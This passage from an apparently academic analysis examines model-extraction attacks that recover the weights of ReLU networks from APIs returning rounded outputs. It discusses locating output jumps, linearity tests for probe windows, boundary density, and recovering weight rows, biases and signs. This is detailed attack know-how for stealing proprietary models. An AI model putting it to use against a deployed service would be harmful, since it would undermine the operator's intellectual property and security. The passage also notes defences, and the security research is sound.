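The example shows this even at N = 4, where s is 0.125 and the output takes only a handful of values. The level is 1 at x1 = 0 and 2 at x1 = 0.1, so there is a jump between them. The level is also 2 at the midpoint, 0.05, but 1 at 0.025, so the jump lies between 0.025 and 0.05. Continuing to halve the interval locates it at x1 = 0.0458. A second search between 1.0 and 1.1 finds the jump from level 6 to level 7 at x1 = 1.0875. The two jumps are five levels apart, so 5 · 0.125/(1.0875 − 0.0458) gives a slope of 0.6.

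If the attacker narrows each jump down to an interval of width δ and takes its middle, the distance is off by at most δ. The relative error of the slope is then about δ divided by the distance, which no longer involves s. Each extra query per jump halves the error. The three estimators compare as follows at s = 0.125:

| Estimator | Queries | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| Level difference between x1 = 0 and 1 | 2 | 0.625 |
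| Least-squares line through 11 points | 11 | 0.625 |
| Two jumps, each located to within 10^−9 | 58 | 0.6, to about one part in a billion |

The jumps can be close together. At N = 8 in the example, neighbouring jumps are 0.013 apart, whereas 64 levels require a window 0.83 long, so the attacker could work in much smaller regions.

Accurate slopes would also solve the problem of small components. Suppose the example had a third input along which the slope is 0.01. At s = 0.125, the jumps along this input would be 12.5 apart, probably too far to find two in one region. But the attacker could measure the slope along x1, which is 0.6, and the slope when x1 and the third input increase by equal amounts, which is 0.61, then subtract to get the missing component. This would not work with the level-difference estimator, because the errors in the two measured slopes would be much larger than their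 difference.

The method has three requirements, and the first is a known rounding rule. The attacker has to know how far apart the thresholds are, but not their exact positions, since a shift common to all of them cancels in the height between two jumps. An oracle that always rounds down, for instance, would give the same slopes. The spacing is easy to know with a fixed step s, but in floating-point formats it changes with the size of the output.

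The oracle also has to compute f very accurately before rounding it. An arithmetic error of size u moves a jump by up to u/|m|, which limits how precisely bisection can locate it. This hardly matters with 64-bit arithmetic. An error of 10^−7, typical of 32-bit arithmetic, would shift the jumps in the example by about 2 × 10^−7, still far less than the distance between them. Random noise added before rounding would be more disruptive, because the level near a jump would vary between queries and a wrong level could send the bisection into the wrong half.

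Finally, both jumps must lie in the same linear region. A stretch within one region contains two jumps if it is at least 2s/|m| long, and at most one if it is shorter than s/|m|. If a neuron switches between the jumps, the attacker gets an average of two slopes, even if bisection locates the jumps precisely. In the example with s = 0.125, the jump after x1 = 1.0875 is at 1.4875, past the point where the second neuron switches on. These two jumps give a slope of 0.3125, although the true slope is 0.6 on one side of the boundary and 0.2 on the other.

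## Testing whether a probe window is linear

Before using a window's slope, an attacker needs a linearity test, which checks from the returned values whether the window lies inside one linear region. The test in the step-spacing attack never rejects a linear window, but it accepts many nonlinear ones, where the measured slopes can be wrong by 20% or more.

### How a critical hyperplane distorts the slope

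Where a window crosses a critical hyperplane, the output has a kink, and its slope changes by some amount Δ. Abad and colleagues write the slope measured across the kink as an average of the two slopes, each weighted by the share of the window on its side of the kink. In the two-neuron example with x2 fixed at 0.2, the window from x1 = 0.2 to 1.4 is centred on 0.8. Five sixths of it lies before the kink at x1 = 1.2, so the measured slope is 5/6 · 0.6 + 1/6 · 0.2 = 0.533.

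The attacker wants the slope at the centre, which is 0.6. If the kink is a distance c from the centre, the slope is different over the last R − c of the window. This moves the output at that end by Δ(R − c) from where a straight line would put it. Dividing by the window's length gives

slope error = |Δ|(R − c)/(2R)

The kink also affects the midpoint comparison from the small-step attack. The gap between the midpoint output and the average of the end outputs, called the residual here, is half of the shift at the end:

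residual = |Δ|(R − c)/2 = R · slope error

For the window above, the residual is 0.4 · 0.2/2 = 0.04, so the slope error is 0.04/0.6 ≈ 0.067. The relation also holds for several kinks, as long as they are all on the same side of the centre.

### The test in the step-spacing attack

Noman and colleagues apply the midpoint comparison to levels and accept a window if

|level at x − ½(level at x − Rd + level at x + Rd)| ≤ max(1.5, 0.1|L|)

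In a linear window, rounding can produce a residual of at most 1 level. Each level differs from f/s by at most ½, so the midpoint contributes up to ½ and the average of the two ends contributes up to another ½. Levels are whole numbers, so the residual is a multiple of ½. It is therefore 0 or ½ unless all three outputs fall exactly halfway between two levels, in which case it can reach 1. The allowance is at least 1.5, so a linear window always passes.

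In property testing, the theory of checking a function's properties with few queries, a test has one-sided error if it can err only on functions that lack the property. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and studies oracles whose answers are off by at most η, which covers rounding with η = s/2. The step-spacing test has one-sided error, so a window that fails it must contain a kink, but passing doesn't rule one out.

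### Errors within the 10% allowance

The estimated slope is Ls/(2R). A residual of 0.1L levels corresponds to a slope error of 0.1Ls/R, which is 20% of the estimate. Measured against the true slope, the error is 17% if the kink lowers the estimate and 25% if it raises it. The rounding step cancels out of this ratio, so finer rounding does not make the test any more sensitive. The window from x1 = 0.2 to 1.4 passes at every setting:

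| N | L | Residual in levels | Allowance | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82 | 5 | 8.2 | 0.534 |
| 16 | 20,972 | 1,311 | 2,097 | 0.533 |
| 32 | about 1.4 billion | about 86 million | about 137 million | 0.533 |

At N = 32 the residual is 86 million levels, of which rounding can explain one, and the window still passes.

With finer rounding, a window can span 64 levels at a smaller half-width, so fewer windows reach a kink. At N = 32, a window in the example needs a half-width of only about 2.5 × 10^−8. The test's weakness therefore matters most at coarse rounding, where windows have to be wide.

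A window with a single kink passes if |Δ|(1 − c/R) is at most 40% of the estimated slope. If |Δ| is below 40% of that slope, the window passes wherever the kink is. Such kinks are probably common in networks with many neurons. Suppose ten active neurons contribute similar amounts to a slope, with random signs. Their sum is typically about √10, or 3.2, times one contribution, so switching one neuron changes the slope by about 31%. By this rough estimate, the test would miss a typical kink in a network with 20 hidden neurons, half of them active, and Noman and colleagues tested networks of that size. The attacker needs the difference between two gradients, and an error of 20% of the slope is more than half of a 31% jump.

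Narrow windows are also a problem because, below 15 levels, the allowance stays at 1.5, which is large compared with L. At the minimum of 4 levels, a residual of 1.5 corresponds to a slope error of 75% of the estimate, though rounding may account for part of that residual. Noman and colleagues report that at N = 16 and below, most windows fail the test and the rest give slopes too noisy to use. Some of that noise may come from kinks the test didn't detect.

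### Kinks on both sides of the centre

The residual can also be small when the slope error is large. Let A be the amount by which kinks to the right of the centre move the output at the right end, and B the corresponding amount at the left end. Then

residual = |A + B|/2

slope error = |A − B|/(2R)

If A and B have opposite signs, they partly cancel in the residual but add up in the slope error. In the example, this happens for the window with R = 1 around x1 = 0.5, which crosses both kinks. Extending the central slope of 0.6 would give outputs of −0.14 and 1.06 at the ends, but the true outputs are 0.1 and 0.94, so B is 0.24 and A is −0.12. The residual is only 0.06, while the slope error is 0.18.

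At N = 8, the three levels are 13, 59 and 120. The average of the outer two is 66.5, so the residual is 7.5. This is within the allowance of 10.7, so the window passes, but the estimated slope is 0.42 instead of 0.6. An attacker who starts at R = 0.001 and keeps multiplying R by 4 has the same problem. At R = 1.024 the levels are 13, 59 and 121, the residual of 8 is again within the allowance, and the search stops with a slope of 0.41.

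Moving the centre of the window with R = 1 to x1 = 0.62 makes the cancellation exact, with levels of 13, 68 and 123 and a residual of zero. No allowance would reject this window, although its estimated slope is 0.43.

Carlini and colleagues knew of a similar weakness in their faster search for critical points. If several neurons switch in an interval, the output at the predicted meeting point can match the prediction by chance, and the search then reports a false critical point and misses the real ones. They call such cases pathological and say that these do not occur in practice. That is plausible for nearly exact outputs, because the neurons' effects would have to cancel almost exactly. With a 10% allowance, they only have to cancel roughly. In the example, windows with R = 1 pass for every centre between about 0.45 and 0.80.

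### Stricter allowances and more points

The simplest improvement is a fixed allowance of 1 level. Linear windows still always pass. If all the kinks are on one side, an accepted window has a true residual of less than 2 levels, so the slope error from the kinks is limited to 4/L of the estimate, or 6% at L = 64 and 0.02% at L = 20,000. At N = 8, the windows with R = 1 now pass only if their centre is within about 0.03 of 0.62.

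A stricter test is the better choice, even though it makes the attacker halve more windows and halving doubles the rounding error. Suppose a window has one kink, in its outer half. If the attacker keeps the window, the slope error is at most |Δ|(R − c)/(2R) + s/(2R). If they halve it, the kink is gone and the error is at most s/R. By these bounds, keeping the window is better only if |Δ|(R − c) is less than s, which means a true residual of less than half a level. Every such window passes with an allowance of 1 level, so a larger allowance gains no accuracy. It may still let the attacker use points they would otherwise discard for having too few levels.

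Comparing the slopes of the two half-windows is equivalent to checking the residual, because it uses the same three levels and the slopes differ by exactly 2s/R times the residual in levels. Rolnick and Körding use this comparison to find boundaries along a line. If the two slopes agree, they drop the middle point from their list. If not, they add a point on each side of it, a third of the way to its neighbour, and compare again. This narrows down the location of a kink once the comparison detects it, but if two kinks cancel at the start, the method drops the midpoint and finds neither.

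New information requires new points. A line between the two end levels predicts a level at every interior point, and in a linear window the returned level differs from the prediction by at most 1. Two extra points are enough to expose the window around x1 = 0.62:

| x1 | Level | Level predicted from the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| −0.38 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.12 | 30 | 40.5 |
| 0.62 | 68 | 68 |
| 1.12 | 106 | 95.5 |
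| 1.62 | 123 | 123 |

The slopes of the four quarters are 0.27, 0.59, 0.59 and 0.27, so the inner quarters also give nearly the right slope. An even stricter check is whether one straight line can pass through the rounding bands of all the points. A linear window never fails this check either.

When the attacker multiplies R by 4, the ends of the previous window lie inside the new one and their levels are already known, so the attacker can use them to test linearity without new queries. If the new window is linear, its slope estimate can differ from the previous one by at most 2.5s/R, where R is the new half-width. In the search that went wrong at R = 1.024, the previous window had R = 0.256 and a slope of 0.61. The limit there is 0.02, but the slopes differ by 0.20, so the new window must contain a kink. Because this test compares slopes directly, it detects kinks that cancel at the midpoint.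 It can miss a kink at the centre, which gives both windows the same blended slope, so the attacker needs the midpoint test as well. Noman and colleagues do not describe such a comparison.

The number of points needed depends on how narrow a departure from the line the attacker wants to catch. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (Arora, Kelman and Meir, 2024) studies functions that differ from every linear function on more than a fraction ε of the inputs. The classic test picks two random points x and y and checks whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). It never rejects a linear function, and on the order of 1/ε queries are both necessary and sufficient to catch the functions that differ this much. Catching a departure that affects 1% of the inputs thus takes on the order of a hundred queries, and no fixed number is enough for arbitrarily small departures. Arora, Bhattacharyya and their co-authors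 point out that a function can take enormous values in a region too small for any test to hit, so they assume that the function is bounded.

Very narrow departures from linearity rarely matter when measuring a slope. If the output leaves the line between two test points and returns to it, its levels at the ends of the window do not change, so the measured slope is still correct outside that narrow stretch. It is wrong at the window's centre only if the centre lies in that stretch.

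### Comparing slopes at distant points

An attacker can check whether the gradients at the window's ends match the gradient at its centre, instead of looking for kinks inside the window. But equal slopes in a single direction do not prove that two points are in the same region. Carlini and colleagues skip an interval in their bisection if the slopes at its two ends are equal. In the example, as the input moves through the origin in the direction (7, −2), the output stays at 0.1, rises to 0.5 and then stays there, so the slopes at both ends are zero even though both neurons have switched.

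Abad and colleagues use a more general version to extend their windows. They first estimate the Jacobian Ĵ at the starting point, which is a matrix containing the gradient of each output of the network. To decide whether a candidate point z belongs to the same region, they take a small step δ from z in a probe direction v and check whether

‖F(z + δv) − F(z) − δĴv‖ ≤ τ

Here F is the vector of outputs and τ is a tolerance for errors in the outputs and in Ĵ. Each probe takes at most two extra queries, and using several directions lowers the risk of accepting a point from another region. A proposed variant needs no baseline. It measures the slope along the same probe direction at both points and compares the two.

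Abad and colleagues warn that the check is a heuristic and "not a certificate of cell membership", a cell being their term for a linear region. Different regions can have the same slopes in all the tested directions, and a check at the end points cannot rule out boundaries in between. The result also depends on the quality of Ĵ. In the example, suppose the attacker knows the gradient (0.6, 0.3) at (0.5, 0.2) and tests the point (1.5, 0.2), where the gradient is (0.2, 0.7). A probe along x1 reveals the difference, but a probe in the direction (1, 1) does not, because both gradients give the same slope there. That direction is parallel to the critical line between the two regions, and crossing the line does not change the slope parallel to it. A random direction is very unlikely to be exactly parallel, but it can be close enough for the errors to hide the difference.

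Output rounding rules out small probe steps. The two answers in each probe can together be off by s, so τ must be at least s to avoid rejecting good points. Even with a perfect baseline, the attacker is then sure to notice a slope change Δ along the probe only if δ|Δ| exceeds 2s. For Δ = 0.4 at N = 8, this takes a step of about 0.04, and longer steps are more likely to cross a boundary. Choosing τ is difficult even without output rounding, because a small τ rejects good intervals and a large one accepts bad ones. In 32-bit arithmetic, about half of the intervals that Abad and colleagues accepted crossed a boundary.

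All of these tests are stronger when the network has several outputs, and they need no extra queries because each query returns every output. The tests can miss a kink only if its effect is small or cancels in every output. Noman and colleagues could not use this because the networks they attacked have a single output.

The tests compare as follows. "One side" means that all the kinks are on the same side of the centre.

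| Test | Extra queries | Linear windows rejected | Bad windows accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, allowance max(1.5, 0.1\|L\|) | 1 per point, shared by all its windows | None | Slope errors up to about 20% with kinks on one side, more with kinks on both |
| Midpoint, allowance 1 | The same | None | Slope errors up to 4/L with kinks on one side, more if kinks on both sides cancel |
| Two half-windows | The same | None if the tolerance is at least 2s/R | The same as for the midpoint test with an equivalent allowance |
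| Two further interior points, allowance 1 | 2 per window | None | Kinks that shift all the tested levels by less than about 2 |
| Comparison with the previous window | None | None if the tolerance is at least 2.5s/R | Kinks near the centre |
| Consistency test of Abad and colleagues | Up to 2 per probe | Some if τ is too small or Ĵ is inaccurate | Regions whose slopes agree in the probed directions |

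In a network with 20 inputs, estimating one gradient takes 241 queries. Testing two more interior points in each final window adds 40 queries, and testing one probe at each end of each final window adds up to 80.

None of these tests can prove that a window is linear. Theoretical work gets its guarantees by assuming linearity. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extraction a three-Layer ReLU Network* (2021), for example, computes the exact affine function around a point with steps of length ε, assuming that the function is affine within that distance. In practice, an attacker has to expect some wrong gradients, and even a few can make the extracted copy much less accurate. Jagielski and colleagues, working with unrounded outputs, found that about one gradient estimate in 10,000 was wrong. Each wrong estimate corrupted one weight, which in turn corrupted the neuron's bias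 and every calculation involving that neuron. In the worst case, a copy of a network with 128 hidden neurons gave the same label as the original on only 80% of the test inputs. Retraining the remaining parameters raised this to 99.75%.

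## Enough levels within one linear region

A probe window must be long enough for the output to pass through many levels, yet short enough to avoid every critical hyperplane. If f has slope g in direction d, the output changes by 2|g|R across a window of half-width R, which is 2|g|R/s rounding steps. To be sure of L levels, the attacker needs

R ≥ Ls/(2|g|)

Let r be the distance from x to the nearest boundary along the same line, on whichever side it lies. The window stays inside the region only if R ≤ r. Both conditions can hold only if

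s ≤ 2|g|r/L

In terms of the precision setting, this means N ≥ log₂(L/(|g|r)).

In the two-neuron example, the slope along x1 at (0.5, 0.2) is 0.6 and the nearest boundary is 0.6 away. The output therefore changes by at most 0.72 across the widest symmetric window within the linear region, so 64 levels fit only if the rounding step s is at most 0.72/64, or about 0.011. N = 8 gives a small enough step, but N = 7 does not. At s = 0.125, the same window covers fewer than 6 rounding steps.

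Doubling the slope or the distance doubles the largest allowed s, which lowers the required N by one. Requiring only 4 levels instead of 64 lowers N by four but makes the gradient estimate less accurate.

The number of levels depends on the product of |g| and r, so a small slope reduces it as much as a nearby boundary does. If the slope in the example were 0.01 instead of 0.6, the attacker would need N = 14 to get 64 levels, as they would with a slope of 0.6 at a point only 0.01 from a boundary. The attacker can increase r by moving to a point in the region farther from the boundary. The gradient is the same throughout the region, however, so a flat coordinate stays flat until some neuron switches.

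Estimating the full gradient requires the inequality to hold for every coordinate. Along x2 in the example, the slope is 0.3 and r is 0.7, so getting 64 levels requires N = 9, one setting finer than along x1.

### The distance to the nearest boundary

In a network with one hidden layer, moving a distance t in direction d changes the input of neuron j from w_j·x + b_j to w_j·x + b_j + t(w_j·d). This reaches zero at t = −(w_j·x + b_j)/(w_j·d), so

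r = the smallest value of |w_j·x + b_j| / |w_j·d| over the neurons j

Neurons with w_j·d = 0 don't count, because their inputs stay constant along the line, and neurons with v_j = 0 don't count either. In the example, the two ratios are 0.6/1 and 0.7/1 along x1, and 0.6/0.5 and 0.7/1 along x2. Multiplying a weight row and its bias by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged, so r depends on where the hyperplanes lie, not on the scale of the weights.

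*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives a similar formula for the distance to the nearest boundary in any direction, which also holds for deeper networks. The formula divides each neuron's input by the length of that input's gradient, which in the first layer is the length of w_j. At the example point, this distance is 0.49, less than the 0.6 available along x1.

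The difference between the two distances is larger in networks with many inputs. If a weight row has 784 entries of equal size, each entry is 1/28 of the row's Euclidean norm, so the distance to the hyperplane along a coordinate is 28 times the shortest distance. But the slope of f along a coordinate is typically smaller by the same factor, so |g|r stays roughly the same.

### How many boundaries a line crosses

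The total number of linear regions is a poor measure of the room available to a window. If a network has at least as many inputs as hidden neurons and its weight rows are linearly independent, every combination of active and inactive neurons occurs somewhere in the input space. Noman and colleagues attacked one-hidden-layer networks with 10, 20 and 40 hidden neurons and twice as many inputs. Such networks can have 1,024, about a million and about a trillion regions, respectively. But a straight line crosses each critical hyperplane at most once, so it passes through at most 11, 21 or 41 regions.

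With more layers, a line can cross many more boundaries. Hanin and Rolnick describe a network with only 3n + 4 neurons whose output is a sawtooth with 2^n teeth, but adding a little noise to its weights and biases removes most of the teeth. They proved that in networks with random weights, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. In networks they trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the number of regions along a line stayed close to the number of neurons throughout training. *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Goujon, Etemadi and Unser, 2022) gives a similar result for piecewise linear activations in general. Under its assumptions, the expected density of regions along a path is at most proportional to depth times width times the number of linear pieces in the activation.

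The number of regions in the whole input space grows much faster. The 2023 survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* cites a bound from Hanin and Rolnick's follow-up paper that has the number of inputs as an exponent when there are more neurons than inputs. An attacker needs only a few crossings of each hyperplane and does not have to visit every region, which would be impractical.

Hanin and Rolnick also measured how far 10,000 random points were from the nearest boundary in any direction. During training on MNIST, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. Their theory guarantees only a lower bound of this form, and only for random weights, so the upper figure is just an observation about these networks. The distances for individual points varied over many orders of magnitude. Coarser rounding should therefore make points unusable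 for gradient estimation gradually, starting with those closest to a boundary.

The density of boundaries also depends on the location. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, calculated the expected number of switches along a line when the weights and biases are random and normally distributed. For a single input t and h neurons in the first layer, the expected number per unit length is

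h · σ_w σ_b / (π(σ_b² + σ_w² t²))

where σ_w and σ_b are the standard deviations of the weights and biases. The density is highest at the origin, where it equals h/π times σ_w/σ_b, and far from the origin it falls with the square of the distance.

Özkan and Hirsch compared their theory with networks for classifying breast cancer data. Before training, the theory accurately predicted the number of switches between pairs of samples. Training reduced the number of switches between samples of the same class and increased it between samples of different classes. An attacker who has some typical data could therefore place windows among samples of one class and look for critical hyperplanes on lines between classes.

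The training method also affects the number and size of linear regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) compares four methods on a two-dimensional toy dataset. An ordinary classifier had the most regions, while self-distillation, which trains a network to match another version of itself, produced the largest regions on average.

### Does the number of neurons matter?

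Noman and colleagues expect larger networks to behave much like the small ones they tested, because the geometry of the regions is "set by weight statistics rather than gross parameter count". They are right that parameter count does not set the geometry, since extra inputs add parameters without adding hyperplanes. A 784-32-1 network has 25,120 weights and 32 hidden neurons, while an 80-40-1 network has 3,240 weights and 40 hidden neurons.

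But the number of neurons does matter. Hanin and Rolnick's lower bound on the average distance is a constant divided by the number of neurons and by two statistics that describe how tightly the biases cluster and how large the neurons' gradients are. Özkan and Hirsch's formula also contains both h and the standard deviations.

A rough estimate shows how strongly the limit on s should depend on the width. Take a network with n inputs, h hidden neurons, random weights and small biases, and choose points from a standard normal distribution. The same theory then gives about h/(π√n) crossings per unit length along a coordinate. If the crossings are randomly scattered, the nearest one on either side is on average π√n/(2h) away. For outputs of typical size F, the slope along a coordinate is about F/√n. The number of inputs cancels in the product:

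|g|r ≈ πF/(2h)

If F stays the same, doubling the number of hidden neurons halves the largest permissible s and raises the required N by 1. If the output weights stay the same size instead, F grows in proportion to √h, and the same doubling raises the required N by only 0.5.

According to this estimate, going from 10 to 40 hidden neurons should raise the threshold by up to two settings. For most of the one-hidden-layer networks Noman and colleagues tested, extraction succeeded at N = 18 and failed at N = 16, but they did not test N = 17. A shift of almost two settings could go unnoticed in that gap, and they tested only one network with 40 hidden neurons, so we cannot tell from their results whether width matters. By the same estimate, making a layer a thousand times as wide would raise the threshold by about ten settings.

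The estimate also casts doubt on their explanation for the threshold, that windows cannot span enough levels within one region at N = 16 and below. With 20 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and outputs of about 1, a typical slope is 0.22 and the nearest boundary is about 0.7 away. At N = 16, a window needs a half-width of only 0.0044 to span 64 levels, or 0.09 if the gradient component is a twentieth of the typical size. By this calculation, a typical coordinate should have room for 64 levels down to about N = 9.

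Trained networks may differ from random ones, but the regions would have to be more than a hundred times smaller than expected. Another reason for doubt is that the attack still worked at N = 8 on the group's one network with two hidden layers, which had 30 hidden neurons. But a shortage of room would explain why the linearity test rejected most windows at N = 16 and below. To settle the question, Noman and colleagues would need to compare the rejected windows with the true distances to the boundaries, which they could calculate from the weights.

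### Making more room

Abad and colleagues suggest measuring the gradient halfway between two neighbouring crossings on a line. In the example, this moves the point from x1 = 0.5 to 0.55 and increases r from 0.6 to 0.65. The new point is as far as possible from the boundaries on that line, but it can still be close to a boundary in another direction.

Windows that extend unequally on the two sides make the choice of point less critical. If the boundaries are at distances r₋ and r₊, the condition becomes

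s ≤ |g|(r₋ + r₊)/L

At x1 = −0.09 in the example, the boundaries are 0.01 and 1.29 away, so a symmetric window can be only 0.02 long, but an unequal one can be 1.3 long. If crossings are randomly scattered along a line, unequal windows are on average twice as long as symmetric ones, which has the same benefit as changing N by one setting. They help most at points close to a boundary. At about one point in 100, the longest symmetric window is shorter than a hundredth of the average gap between crossings. The longest unequal window is that short at only about one point in 20,000.

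Abad and colleagues require a minimum window length, whereas Noman and colleagues require a minimum number of levels. When outputs are rounded, a minimum length limits the absolute error of a gradient component, and a minimum number of levels limits its relative error. The minimum length is therefore usually better for finding the direction of a weight row.

Slopes along any n linearly independent directions determine the gradient, so an attacker can pick steep directions instead of the coordinate axes. In the example, the output rises by 0.9 per unit when x1 and x2 increase together, and the nearest boundary is 0.4 units away. The output can again change by 0.72, so 64 levels fit at N = 8, which they do not in a symmetric window along x2.

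Measuring along a steep direction doesn't improve the level-difference estimate of the x2 component, though. The attacker would have to subtract the slope along x1 from the combined slope, and the total error could reach 0.016. Measuring directly along x2 gives fewer levels, but the error is at most 0.0056 because the window is longer. Steep directions are more useful when the attacker measures the distance between two jumps, because the slopes estimated that way are accurate enough to subtract.

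The two-jump method also works in a much smaller linear region, because an output change of only two rounding steps guarantees two jumps. L in the inequality therefore drops from 64 to 2. In the example, with unequal windows along x1, the largest permissible s is then 0.39.

An attacker can gain even more by moving away from the origin. Scaling the input x by a large factor k makes w_j·x grow in proportion to k and outweigh the bias. The distances to the boundaries then grow roughly in proportion to k, while the slopes stay the same. In the example, the point (3, 10) is in the same region as (0.5, 0.2), but both boundaries are 8 away along x1. Even at s = 0.125, a symmetric window there covers 76.8 rounding steps.

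| Point | Window along x1 | Requirement | Largest s | Smallest N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | symmetric | 64 levels | 0.011 | 8 |
| (0.5, 0.2) | unequal | 64 levels | 0.012 | 8 |
| (0.5, 0.2) | symmetric | 4 levels | 0.18 | 4 |
| (0.5, 0.2) | unequal | two jumps | 0.39 | 3 |
| (3, 10) | symmetric | 64 levels | 0.15 | 4 |

The regions on both sides of a critical hyperplane widen with distance from the origin, unless another hyperplane runs parallel to it, so the attacker can also measure gradient jumps far from the origin. Biases are harder to recover there, because a small error in the direction of a weight row shifts the calculated bias by an amount proportional to the distance from the origin. Noman and colleagues do not report trying such distant points. Querying them requires an oracle that accepts arbitrarily large inputs, which the threat model of Carlini and colleagues assumes.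 An operator could prevent this by accepting only inputs in a normal range, such as valid pixel values, or by rounding outputs to a fixed number of significant digits, so that the rounding step grows with the output.

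## From local gradients to weights

A measured gradient mixes the weight rows of all active neurons. To separate them, the step-spacing attack compares gradients at neighbouring points on random lines. It then works out each neuron's bias and sign, and finally fits the output weights.

### Collecting gradient jumps

Noman and colleagues pick a random starting point and direction, sample points uniformly along that line, and estimate the full gradient at each. They then subtract each gradient from the next one along the line. The difference is only measurement noise if both points lie in the same region, and is the gradient jump, ±v_j w_j, if one neuron switches between them. The attack keeps a difference as a candidate if its length exceeds a fraction θ of the length of the longer gradient, and repeats the process on new lines until it has about 200 candidates.

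In the two-neuron example at N = 8, with windows of half-width 0.5, the measured gradients are (0.602, 0.297) at (0.5, 0.2) and (0.203, 0.703) at (2, 0.2). Their difference is (−0.398, 0.406). The true jump is (−0.4, 0.4), so the measured direction is off by about half a degree.

Both gradients contribute errors to a jump. With half-widths R_a and R_b, each component of the jump is off by at most

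s/(2R_a) + s/(2R_b)

The shorter window contributes most of this sum, so the difference is inaccurate if either gradient is. The error is also larger relative to the jump than to the gradients, because the jump is usually smaller than they are. At 64 levels, each slope is accurate to 1.6%, so the difference can be off by about 3% of the slope. For a neuron that changes the slope by 31%, that is a tenth of the jump. At the fallback of 4 levels, the error can reach half the slope, which is larger than that neuron's jump.

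This makes θ hard to choose. It has to be above about 3% to reject noise from well-measured gradients, but noise from 4-level windows can exceed even a threshold of about 30%. Raising θ that far would discard real jumps from neurons with a modest influence on the output. The jump from such a neuron may still exceed θ on another line, where fewer other neurons are active and the gradients are shorter.

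### When two neurons switch between sample points

If two critical hyperplanes lie between neighbouring sample points, the candidate is the sum of two jumps. This happens often unless the attacker samples densely. Suppose the sample points and crossings are scattered at random along the line. With equal numbers of each, only about a quarter of the crossings are the only crossing between two neighbouring sample points. With ten times as many sample points as crossings, the share rises to about 83%. For a network with 20 inputs and a line with 10 crossings, reaching that share takes 100 gradients, or 24,100 queries at 241 per gradient.

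Coarse rounding makes the problem worse. The attack compares gradients at consecutive valid points, so each point the linearity test rejects leaves a wider gap, which is more likely to contain two crossings.

If the network has several outputs, an attacker can detect these mixtures. Abad and colleagues subtract Jacobians, which have one row per output. If one neuron switches, every row of the difference is a multiple of the same weight row, so the matrix has rank one. A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one parts ordered by size, combines all the rows into a single estimate of the weight row. If two neurons switch, a second large part usually appears. This check doesn't work for a network with one output, because the difference is a single row and can't have rank above one. An attacker can instead measure another gradient inside the gap and see whether the jump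 splits in two.

### Grouping the candidates

The attack next sorts the candidates by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) into as many groups as there are hidden neurons. Jumps from the same neuron are parallel, but their signs depend on the direction in which the line crosses the hyperplane. The attack must therefore treat opposite vectors as equal and give all candidates in a group the same sign. It then takes the componentwise median of each group as that neuron's weight row, up to sign and scale.

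Mixed jumps rarely form a group of their own. Ten neurons have ten jump directions, but their 45 pairs can produce 90 different mixtures, so each mixture occurs less often. Mixtures are most harmful when one of the two jumps is much longer. If the rows are perpendicular and one jump is five times as long as the other, the mixture has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the longer one and can easily join its group. A few such mixtures shift the median less than they would shift the mean. The median also reduces ordinary noise. With ten candidates whose errors are independent, its typical error is about 40% of a single candidate's.

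With 200 candidates, a network with 10 hidden neurons has an average of 20 per neuron, but a network with 40 has only 5. Lines cross some hyperplanes much more often than others, so a few neurons may have one candidate or none. The attack still forms the prescribed number of groups, so a group that mixes candidates from different neurons may take a missing neuron's place.

Cosine similarity also merges neurons whose weight rows are parallel but whose biases differ. In a one-hidden-layer network, an attacker could often tell them apart by the position of the crossings or by jump length, which is the same at every crossing of a given neuron.

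### Recovering the biases

At a point x* on the critical hyperplane, w_j·x* + b_j = 0, so the bias is −w_j·x*. Noman and colleagues use the midpoint between the two sample points as x* and take the median over the group. The crossing can be anywhere between the points, so a single estimate may be off by up to half the gap. The errors fall on both sides and the median reduces them, but finer rounding does not remove them because they depend on the spacing of the sample points, not on s.

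The attacker can calculate the crossing much more accurately from data they already have. Let u = x_b − x_a, let g_a and g_b be the two gradients, and let the crossing be a fraction t of the way from x_a to x_b. Abad and colleagues use the fact that the two affine pieces agree there:

f(x_a) + t g_a·u = f(x_b) − (1 − t) g_b·u

Solving for t gives

t = (f(x_b) − f(x_a) − g_b·u) / ((g_a − g_b)·u)

In the example, with x_a = (0.5, 0.2) and x_b = (2, 0.2), the exact values give t = 0.28/0.6, which places the crossing at x1 = 1.2. With rounded outputs at N = 8, the results are:

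| Quantity | True value | From the midpoint | From continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing along x1 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.186 |
| Bias, with the row scaled to start with 1 | −1 | −1.046 | −0.982 |

The difference between the midpoint method and the continuity formula grows with finer rounding. At N = 32, the continuity formula is accurate to a few billionths, while the midpoint still gives a bias of about −1.05. The error in this bias shifts the output by 0.02, or more than 40 million rounding steps, wherever the second neuron is active.

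If ℓ is the distance between the sample points, Δ the change of slope along the line and ε the largest error in either slope, the calculated crossing is off by at most about

(s + ℓε) / |Δ|

The formula therefore works poorly for weak kinks. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) found the same with 64-bit outputs. They kept only crossings with a large change of slope when refining weights, which made the first layer of one network about three times as precise. In a network with many inputs, measuring the two slopes along the line directly also helps, because calculating them from the gradients combines the errors of all the components. If the network has several outputs, each gives its own value of t. Abad and colleagues combine these values by least squares, which gives the most influence to the outputs with the largest kinks.

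### Recovering the signs

The attacker still does not know on which side of its hyperplane each neuron is active. For small networks, Noman and colleagues try every combination of signs, fit the output weights for each, and keep the combination with the smallest residual error. Carlini and colleagues use the same search for the last hidden layer of networks where their faster method fails. Each added neuron doubles the number of combinations, so 10 neurons have 1,024, 20 have about a million, and 40 have about 10^12.

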